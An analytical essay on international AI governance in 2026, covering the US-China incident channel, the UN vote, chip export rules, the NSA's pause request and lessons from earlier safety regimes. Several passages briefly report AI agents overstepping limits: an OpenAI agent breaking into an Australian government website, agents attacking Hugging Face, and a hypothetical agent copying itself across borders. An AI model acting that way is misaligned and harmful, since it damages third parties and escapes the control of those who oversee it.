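Standing beside Trump at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had attributed a less cooperative message to him that morning. Roytburg notes that looser American controls on advanced chips were among Xi's main requests for the visit. More chips would help Chinese developers catch up, whatever they did about safety.

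Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, believes China missed an earlier industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again", as reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). A government that thinks this way would see being the only one to slow down as a very bad outcome, perhaps worth less than the 0 in the table.

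China also presents itself as the champion of countries without frontier developers. According to Mills, its Xiong'an Vision of October 2026 calls for AI rules centred on the UN and for more open-source cooperation with developing nations. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many poorer countries share that concern, and it also suits Beijing, which wants the United States to relax its chip controls. Public statements can't show which goal Beijing would put first if it had to choose.

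### The UN vote of November 2026

The UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI in November. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the UN's count as 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42.

The Russian draft resolution supports the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The draft also affirms a central coordinating role for the UN and calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), an article by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report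 in the newspaper Коммерсантъ, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and says the draft excludes military uses.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, possibly meaning open-source models, since Russia acknowledged earlier complaints on that subject. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft would influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, replied that some countries opposed giving priority to development and did not want the draft to express concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology.

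The 79 to 57 vote is better evidence that governments disagree about what international AI governance is for than of how many support safety. Norway voted no, although its prime minister had led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models two months earlier, and neither Russian report mentions any limit on what frontier developers may do. Many governments want access to the technology and a say in its rules, while Norway and its partners in the Call want control over the most capable models. A supranational body would need its members to agree on a goal before it could enforce one, and governments split even over a text about two existing bodies.

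The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. If it passes, it will not bind anyone, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

### When competition helps

Competition can also make AI safer. Customers avoid products that leak their data or damage their systems, and a government buying AI for its army wants it to obey orders. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned". Balakrishnan made a similar argument about countries, comparing rules to the brakes that let someone drive a car fast. On this view, a state with good safeguards could deploy AI more widely than a careless rival, and racing alone would be worth less than 4.

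Pursuing both safety and advantage works best when a careless competitor suffers for its own mistakes. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which those who skip precautions move faster but bear the risk of a setback themselves. Even so, they tend to win when the race is short. According to the paper, regulating regardless of the conditions can also do harm, because cautious development is not always better for society. With frontier AI, much of the damage can fall on someone else, as it did when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. A loss of control could harm every country, including the careful ones.

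A second objection is that slowing down may hand the lead to whoever cares least about safety, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Gan's results partly support this. When one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the world gets only part of the benefit. Safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that closed American models refused to help his company defend itself against OpenAI's agents, so his team used an open Chinese model instead. These are good reasons for a state to avoid slowing down alone or adopting clumsy restrictions, but they don't count against a verifiable rule that would slow all the leading developers together.

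Governments also answer to voters, who may care more about safety than about winning a race. Australia's government announced a dedicated AI regulator less than seven weeks after it disclosed the Medicare breach. Such pressure can bring a government back to its safety goal without help from an international body, at least in a democracy. But it tends to come only after a visible accident, and from people who live in the country. If an American AI agent corrupts patient records in a foreign hospital, the patients can complain to their own government, but they can't vote in an American election.

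## Coordination between the United States and China

The United States and China host most of the leading frontier developers, and no authority above them can give orders to both. They can still coordinate by telling each other what they see and adjusting their actions to fit, as two captains do when each signals which way their ship will turn. But each government decides for itself what to reveal, whether to answer and whether to act, and nobody can overrule a government that chooses wrongly.

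### Two controllers over one process

Two air disasters illustrate the *STPA Handbook*'s warning about two controllers acting on one process. In the first, American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller aboard a surveillance aircraft handled traffic heading to the no-fly zone, and another handled traffic inside it. The helicopters entered the zone without a proper handover between the two controllers, and neither warned the fighters about them. Leveson, who analysed the case at length, counts this lack of coordination among many causes.

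In the other disaster, both controllers acted. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The airliner's automatic warning system signaled its crew to climb, while an air traffic controller in Zurich told them to descend. The crew followed the controller. The cargo plane was also descending, as its own warning system had signaled, and the planes collided, killing 71 people.

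American and Chinese regulators supervise different companies, so they often have no process in common. That changes when a model or an agent crosses the border. Suppose criminals run an agent on rented American servers, using a Chinese model that anyone can download. Beijing might expect Washington to shut down the servers, while Washington waits for Beijing to get help from the developer. Or suppose an agent has copied itself onto computers in both countries. Chinese investigators leave the computers in China running to trace the other copies, but American officials shut theirs down at once, cutting the connections the investigators were following. If the Americans also block traffic from China, Beijing may mistake this defensive measure for the start of an attack.

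A quick call or a rule about who has priority might prevent any of this. After the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, aviation authorities clarified that pilots must follow the onboard system when it contradicts a controller. Two governments could agree in advance that the one hosting the computers acts first.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they did not agree on a way to verify it.

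Talks resumed under President Trump. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that the two leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon after the summit that China's announcement of the dialogue gave no time frame and that Washington had not yet issued a similar one.

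US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The summary of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the exchanges within consultations on economic and trade issues, which is an unusual setting for discussing such a system.

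After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments published separate texts. The American one is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) carries the Chinese one. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them together, and they are very close:

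| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government continued to call it AI. The difference is harmless while the two terms mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble if American officials later reserved "super intelligence" for the most capable models.

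In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would give prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, he added that the governments planned to exchange best practices for testing models before release. He gave no start date.

### The Shenzhen meeting

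Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump spoke afterwards of guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) and other press reports differ on whether these were "minimum" or "joint" guardrails, and none describes any of them.

Bessent was more specific the next day in a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made with AI, and in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would require a person to take part every time a drone picks a target, while the second might only require a person to approve the start of an operation.

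The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. The military agreement rests on Bessent's spoken account, and the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The Lima statement covered much less, but both governments put it in writing.

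It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took "the next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If that reading is right, the session may have been a few minutes of a conversation that also covered tariffs and Taiwan. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

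### What the Cold War agreements specified

Commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone", the teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. Their memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit, the number of machines at each end and the encryption method. Each side wrote in its own language, to avoid hasty translation by the sender, and promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Operators tested the link every hour.

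American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a serious crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. The message removed a reason for the Soviet government to misread what its radar operators might see, without giving it any orders.

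The hotline agreement let the leaders decide what was worth a message, but a second agreement, in 1971, required each government to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Each side also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk, even if it did not know who was responsible.

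The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 covered the ordinary behaviour of American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of one another, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and to announce dangerous exercises in advance. They reported incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

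All of this worked without a higher authority, partly because both sides feared the same accident and partly because each could see what the other did. A captain knows within minutes whether the other ship has turned, but a government may have no comparable way to check whether another has shut down an AI agent as promised.

### How the AI channel would work

The public record on the AI channel is much thinner.

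| Question | What officials have said | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Serious ones involving each country's models | A definition, a threshold, any examples |
| Who sends and who answers? | The two governments | The offices, their hours, the part companies play |
| How does the receiver know a message is genuine? | Nothing | The whole procedure |
| What may the receiver do with it? | The aim is to reduce misunderstandings | Any duty to reply, act or keep the message secret |

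Some of this may exist in private. Governments have good reasons not to publish encryption methods, but they could publish a definition of an incident without helping an attacker. Companies will need that definition to know what to report.

The definition is also the hardest part. In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security, and in November of serious incidents involving each country's models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they harmed an American company, so Washington could reasonably have treated the attack as a domestic matter, although Chinese developers might have had the same weakness in their test environments. The phrase "each country's models" is awkward too, because once anyone can download a model, its country of origin is a poor guide to who is running it. A duty like the one in the 1971 agreement would avoid some of these arguments. Each government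 would have to report any agent it found operating without human control and able to reach the other country, whoever had built it.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Whoever answers must be able to reach people who can act, even at night and during holidays. A Treasury official may be good at negotiating such a channel but would be an odd choice to operate it. Lim and Kok also note that the plan leaves out the private sector, whose staff will usually be the first to know of an incident. In the Medicare case, most of the delay arose inside OpenAI, where a direct line between capitals would not have helped.

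Authentication has become harder since 1963, because AI can imitate a minister's voice. A dedicated encrypted link with keys exchanged in person would prevent most forgeries, but it would not show whether a genuine message is true. If Chinese agents broke into an American power company, Beijing could call a deliberate attack an accident, and the Americans would need logs or an inspection to check.

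The receiver could use a truthful warning to block an agent or alert possible victims, but also to learn how weak the sender's security is. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, said in July that talks with China help Washington understand Chinese vulnerabilities and even "how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read her remark, and unless the two governments limit what a receiver may do with a warning, each has a reason to send as little as possible.

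### Lines that nobody answered

China and the United States already have several crisis lines, but their record is poor. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan island, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to get an answer. Beijing cancelled several series of military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

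The equipment probably worked in most of these cases. Chinese officers may be unwilling to speak before their leaders settle on a position, and some Chinese strategists argue that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China. An AI channel that depends on good relations could therefore fail when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of the détente. But the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make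 stability more durable.

Routine contact may help more than another hotline. The post *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to acquire "a habit of talking". The hourly tests of the Moscow hotline and the navies' yearly meetings were routines of this kind. A monthly exchange about minor AI incidents would show each government whether the other responds when little is at stake.

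### Are two states enough?

The case for relying on these two governments is fairly strong. They have legal authority over most of the developers whose models could do the greatest damage, so a warning can go straight to someone able to stop them. Two governments can also agree faster than 190. Trump rejected global regulation of AI again in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but his administration itself proposed this channel. The two governments don't have to trust each other first. Sun thinks it is enough that both recognise they are vulnerable, and in the earlier example of two racing states, better information could be enough to stop a race caused only by mutual doubt. Other countries would also benefit, as they did when Washington and Moscow avoided a nuclear war.

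But a government learns little from an accident notice about how fast its rival is developing the next model. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel would do little to reduce competition. The channel also gives neither government a way to make the other stop a dangerous project.

Neither September text entitles countries outside the arrangement to a warning. Kenya, for example, would have no right to one if the hospital in country B were there and the agent came from California. The channel would also have been a poor fit for the Medicare breach, which involved an American model and an Australian victim. If the United States had used it anyway, China might have learned of a security flaw in an Australian government website before Australia did.

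The United States and China could agree to keep an AI accident quiet to avoid a panic, while people in a third country went on using the affected system. The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis is an uncomfortable precedent. Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and neither he nor Khrushchev told the Turkish government. After an AI accident, the United States might tell its allies and China its partners, but countries close to neither would have to wait to find out.

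Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council in September for a global alert system. Even without one, the two governments could promise to copy each warning to any country whose computers or citizens are at risk. They would need a list of contacts and a rule about who calls, and neither text provides for these.

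## Whether a few host jurisdictions could do the job alone

Other countries would have less need of warnings if Washington and Beijing prevented the accidents in the first place. A level above the host jurisdictions, the states or unions with legal power over a frontier developer because its company, staff or computers are there, might then be unnecessary. That argument needs four claims to be true:

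1. Only a few jurisdictions host frontier development.
2. The governments there are able to control it.
3. They would use that power to prevent harm abroad as well as at home.
4. Frontier AI will stay in those places.

If all four hold, an international body would add meetings and delay but little safety.

The Trump administration comes closest to making this case. It opposes global rules for AI, yet it orders or asks American developers to hold back particular models. However, its public objections are more about sovereignty than safety. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes a milder argument that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI rules, and that a loose network will probably remain the main mechanism, as in finance and food safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers national regulation alongside three international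 options, but still asks how governments could be sure that nobody is secretly training an unsafe model.

### Where the models and chips come from

The best models come almost entirely from two countries, the United States and China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the American model Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, with 337. China is even closer on another index from the same company. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi had scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both on 53.

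Computing power is similarly concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%, although their list covered only a minority of the world's total. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and its leading factories are in Taiwan.

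Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few jurisdictions today, but these include at least two rivals. If the United States and all its allies agreed on a limit, it would still not cover the developer of a model that ranked second in the world in October.

### The NSA asks for a pause

The best recent evidence that a host government can control its developers comes from cryptography. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have told the US government that they are making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that this alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, and that the administration asked the companies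 to pause the work.

VandeHei says it is unclear whether all three companies paused. Unnamed sources told Reuters that they did, with Anthropic on hold since October and Google almost at a standstill since November (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post).

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI replied publicly on 5 December. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries and that "American labs are not the only research labs".

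If Reuters' sources are right, the US government stopped a line of research at three of the world's leading developers without a new law or a court order. VandeHei says the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to find flaws in the best models by attacking them. Even if states allowed it, an international body would take years to assemble similar skills and staff.

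However, this control depends on cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such sensitive work. A company that disagreed might test whether the government's requests are binding. The NSA is considering firmer rules, including security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant finding, but Reuters could not determine whether they would be compulsory or who would enforce them. The US government's attempt to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent. It failed partly because the mathematics was already public and programmers abroad could write the same software.

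### The chip rule of November 2026

Chips are easier to control than mathematics, because somebody has to manufacture and ship them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026).

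*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone who exports or passes on the covered chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The rule applies worldwide. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would reach it, whereas frontier developers use tens of thousands of chips.

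Operators can't easily avoid the threshold by splitting a data centre in two, because linked sites count together. A later change of customers can also make a licence necessary. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain one.

Because the United States controls technology that other states need, it can set conditions for a data centre in Brazil without asking Brazil. This brings it close to acting as a supranational body by itself.

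The rule doesn't make anyone train a model more safely, though. It restricts who may use the chips, so an American developer with a large enough data centre can train what it likes. It also depends on what sellers know about their customers, and a customer can conceal its parent company without much difficulty. Still, the rule and the NSA's request are impressive evidence of what the American government can do. China's government has shown less in public, but it already requires developers to register public generative AI services with its internet regulator, and it could very probably stop a Chinese company if it wanted to.

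### Harm that falls on somebody else

A government that can prevent harm abroad may still not think it worth the expense. In economics, an external cost is one that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a factory owner who doesn't live downwind has too little reason to buy a smoke filter.

Suppose a safeguard would cost American developers $50 million a year and prevent damage averaging $20 million a year in the United States and $80 million elsewhere. It is worth having, since it prevents $100 million of damage for $50 million. But a government that counts each dollar of foreign damage as ten cents sees a benefit of only $28 million and doesn't require the safeguard. It would do so only if it counted each dollar of foreign damage as more than 37.5 cents.

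Friendly neighbours have this problem too. In the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada had full legal power over the smelter, but the jobs and profits were Canadian and the farmers were American. The two governments eventually sent the dispute to a tribunal, which held Canada responsible and in 1941 set limits on the fumes.

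The bias matters less when the possible damage is enormous. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output. If an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $20 trillion, spread across countries in proportion to output, the expected loss is $200 billion, and the American share is $50 billion. A US government that cared only about Americans would still pay $10 billion to prevent it. Self-interest therefore protects better against a worldwide loss of control than against an agent that corrupts records in one foreign hospital.

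Rivalry can undo even this. If the same government believes the precaution would give China a lead worth $100 billion, it weighs that against the $50 billion and carries on without the precaution, even though this choice would leave the world as a whole worse off.

The encryption case fits this pattern. American banks, hospitals and government agencies use the same internet as everyone else, so Washington had strong domestic reasons to act. It was slower to tell the public. The companies began private talks with the government in the summer, and the NSA issued its warning on 2 December. Some secrecy was sensible, since an early announcement might have helped attackers. But the agency that would see new weaknesses first is responsible for both protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones, and a bank in São Paulo can't know how the agency weighs the two. Public accounts don't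 show whether Washington warned other governments during those months.

Host governments sometimes protect foreigners because they value trade and good relations, or because their companies fear lawsuits and lost customers. These motives are strongest when the victim is rich, important or able to retaliate, but the countries that most need protection fit that description least. Even between close allies, this protection can come slowly, as the Medicare breach showed.

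### A lead of three to seven months

Other people can soon download something almost as good as frontier AI, which further weakens the claim that it will stay where it is. Raschka measures the delay by taking an open-weight model's score and looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found on its own index that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026.

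The delay is longer in cybersecurity, where a host government might most want to hold something back. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a delay of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

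It isn't certain that the gap is closing. Raschka puts it, on the day of release, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which isn't a steady trend. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap is probably larger. But even a constant gap is a problem. If the US government keeps a model with dangerous hacking skills off the market, it may gain about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar skills.

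Half a year is useful if people use it to make repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI, which learned of the encryption problem before almost anyone, expect to finish moving their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. Most organisations will take longer. Attackers may not need the newest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how an open model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

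In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred that the five governments no longer believe they can keep such capabilities from malicious users. This is his interpretation of a call to improve defences, but a reasonable one.

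Defenders of host control can reasonably reply that Kimi comes from China and Ergo from the United States, so the same two governments could forbid their developers to publish the weights of dangerous models. But both governments are moving away from such restrictions. China calls for more open-source cooperation with developing countries. The November chip rule formally removed an American export control category for model weights, which Washington had already announced it would not enforce. A ban would also not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

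New developers may also appear elsewhere. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) describes governments funding national computing infrastructure and domestically trained models. Most of these projects won't reach the frontier, but a developer six months behind today's leaders can already cause some of the harms that worry governments. Each additional country also makes an informal agreement among hosts harder to keep.

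### Choosing what to make international

A middle position accepts that national governments should do most of the work and asks which tasks they cannot do well separately. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compared nine policy areas using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- Cross-border harm: one country's failure injures people in another.
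- Regulatory arbitrage: companies move to wherever the rules are weakest.
- Uneven capacity: some governments lack the staff or equipment to regulate well.
- Interoperability: incompatible national rules split markets or make safety measures less effective.

They found strong benefits from international work on model evaluations, oversight of companies that rent out computing power, incident monitoring, risk management protocols and content provenance (tracing where text or an image came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, bias and the distribution of chips. These are judgements about incentives rather than measurements. Bengio and colleagues list the same four problems, but Stephen Clare worked on both documents, so the agreement isn't independent support.

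Applied to three of the tasks that matter most for frontier AI, the factors look like this:

| | Model testing | Computing power | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border harm | A danger that testers miss reaches every country where people use the model | A system running in one country can do damage in another | The victim and the developer may be in different countries |
| Regulatory arbitrage | A company can launch first where testing is lightest | A customer can rent where providers ask the fewest questions | A company may owe no report where it does its riskiest tests |
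| Uneven capacity | Few governments can test the best models | Few can tell what a large data centre is doing | Many cannot trace an agent back to its developer |
| Interoperability | Separate tests duplicate work and give scores that nobody can compare | Providers face different rules on identifying customers | Every regulator has its own form and deadline |

The case for an international level is strongest for incident reports, because the developer's government and the victim's each see only part of what happened. Countries can pool these reports without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

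A host's own institute is best placed to run the tests, since it is close to the company and can keep secrets. But the testing method is worth sharing between countries. *Position* (2026) points out that otherwise the same system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another. It recommends common technical formats that let computers read and compare risk information, alongside national laws. It also warns that expensive standards could shut out small companies and those from poorer countries.

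The November rule helps explain why Dennis and colleagues found different results for chips and for computing services. Few companies make the chips, so one powerful state can control much of their distribution alone. But learning what a customer does with chips in a Malaysian data centre requires the operator's records, and Malaysia's government is better placed to demand them than the US government is.

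International rules also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues mention long negotiations, less national sovereignty and fewer chances to experiment. If every country had adopted the same flawed test in 2024, nobody would have had a better one to compare it with. A body that shares results and agrees on formats would be less likely to cause this problem than one that imposes a single rulebook.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Host governments would still regulate, and the organisation would check whether they did. This would directly address the problem of hosts' willingness to regulate, provided that a host lost something when it failed the check.

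### Countries with no frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. To them, host control would mean accepting the risk while others make the decisions.

Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have a concrete grievance over the chip rule. Washington added licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to these countries, citing the danger that the chips would end up in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule excludes qualifying buyers and users headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. An American cloud company may therefore be able to equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The five governments can comment until 19 January 2027, like any member of the public, but they have no vote. A host country can thus limit other countries' access to AI technology without promising them anything about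 their safety.

Countries outside the host jurisdictions have some power as customers, as the European Commission's authority over American companies shows. Brazil and Indonesia each have more than 200 million people. If enough large markets required independent testing of commercial products, such testing might become normal everywhere without a treaty.

Market power does little about models that are never sold, though, and when criminals use a downloaded model, there may be no seller to fine. A country can also depend too heavily on a particular AI service to credibly threaten to do without it.

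### How much of the argument survives

The strongest part of the case for relying on host governments is their ability to act. They can hold back models, halt research and cut off chips, and no international body could do these things faster at present. This is a good reason to leave the power to stop a developer with them. They also have a reason to use that power when a disaster would badly hurt their own country too, as long as they don't fear a rival more.

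The claim that host governments need no international level above them is much weaker. It depends on governments showing a concern for foreigners that they rarely show, on two rivals cooperating, and on a lead over downloadable models that currently lasts only months. The defensible version is that a few host governments should exercise most of the control, while other countries help set the goal, receive warnings and can check the results.

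Checking matters even if the hosts behave well, because at present they cannot prove that they do. If the NSA holds back a model in secret, the Chinese government can't tell whether the agency judged the model too dangerous to use or wants to keep a useful model for itself.

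## How accidents and crises created international safety bodies

Governments have given international bodies a role in the safety of ships, banks and nuclear power, often soon after something went badly wrong. An international controller for frontier AI may not be created until after an AI disaster if such bodies usually arise this way, but some disasters produced no such body, and governments have also made strong agreements without a disaster. The powers they granted quickly were mostly for sharing information.

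### The Titanic

The Titanic hit an iceberg on the night of 14 April 1912 and sank within three hours, killing more than 1,500 of the 2,201 people aboard. Its lifeboats had room for 1,178 people, but the law required space in boats and rafts for only 962. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, traced the shortage to a table that the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for British shipping, had issued in 1894. The table set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, but its last row covered every ship of "10,000 and upwards". The largest emigrant steamer in 1894 was just under 13,000 tons, while the Titanic was 46,328 tons.

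Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board of Trade's nautical adviser until 1911, told the Titanic inquiry why he had not updated the lifeboat table. Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, ships were getting stronger, and owners already carried more boats than the rules required, so he thought the state should hold off on changing them. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, found much of this persuasive but concluded that it did not justify the delay. The regulator's process model was still based on the ships of 1894. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by setting a threshold for today's models and not updating it.

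Governments had tried to agree on common rules before the Titanic sank. *The International Ice Patrol* (Khan, 2017) describes how proposals from an 1889 conference in Washington stalled, partly because Britain preferred to write its own rules and invite others to accept them. After the sinking, *British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry* (Mersey, 1912) recommended an international conference. It opened in London in November 1913, and the delegates signed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea on 20 January 1914. The Spectator (1914) marvelled that they had almost all agreed on such a technical subject in two months.

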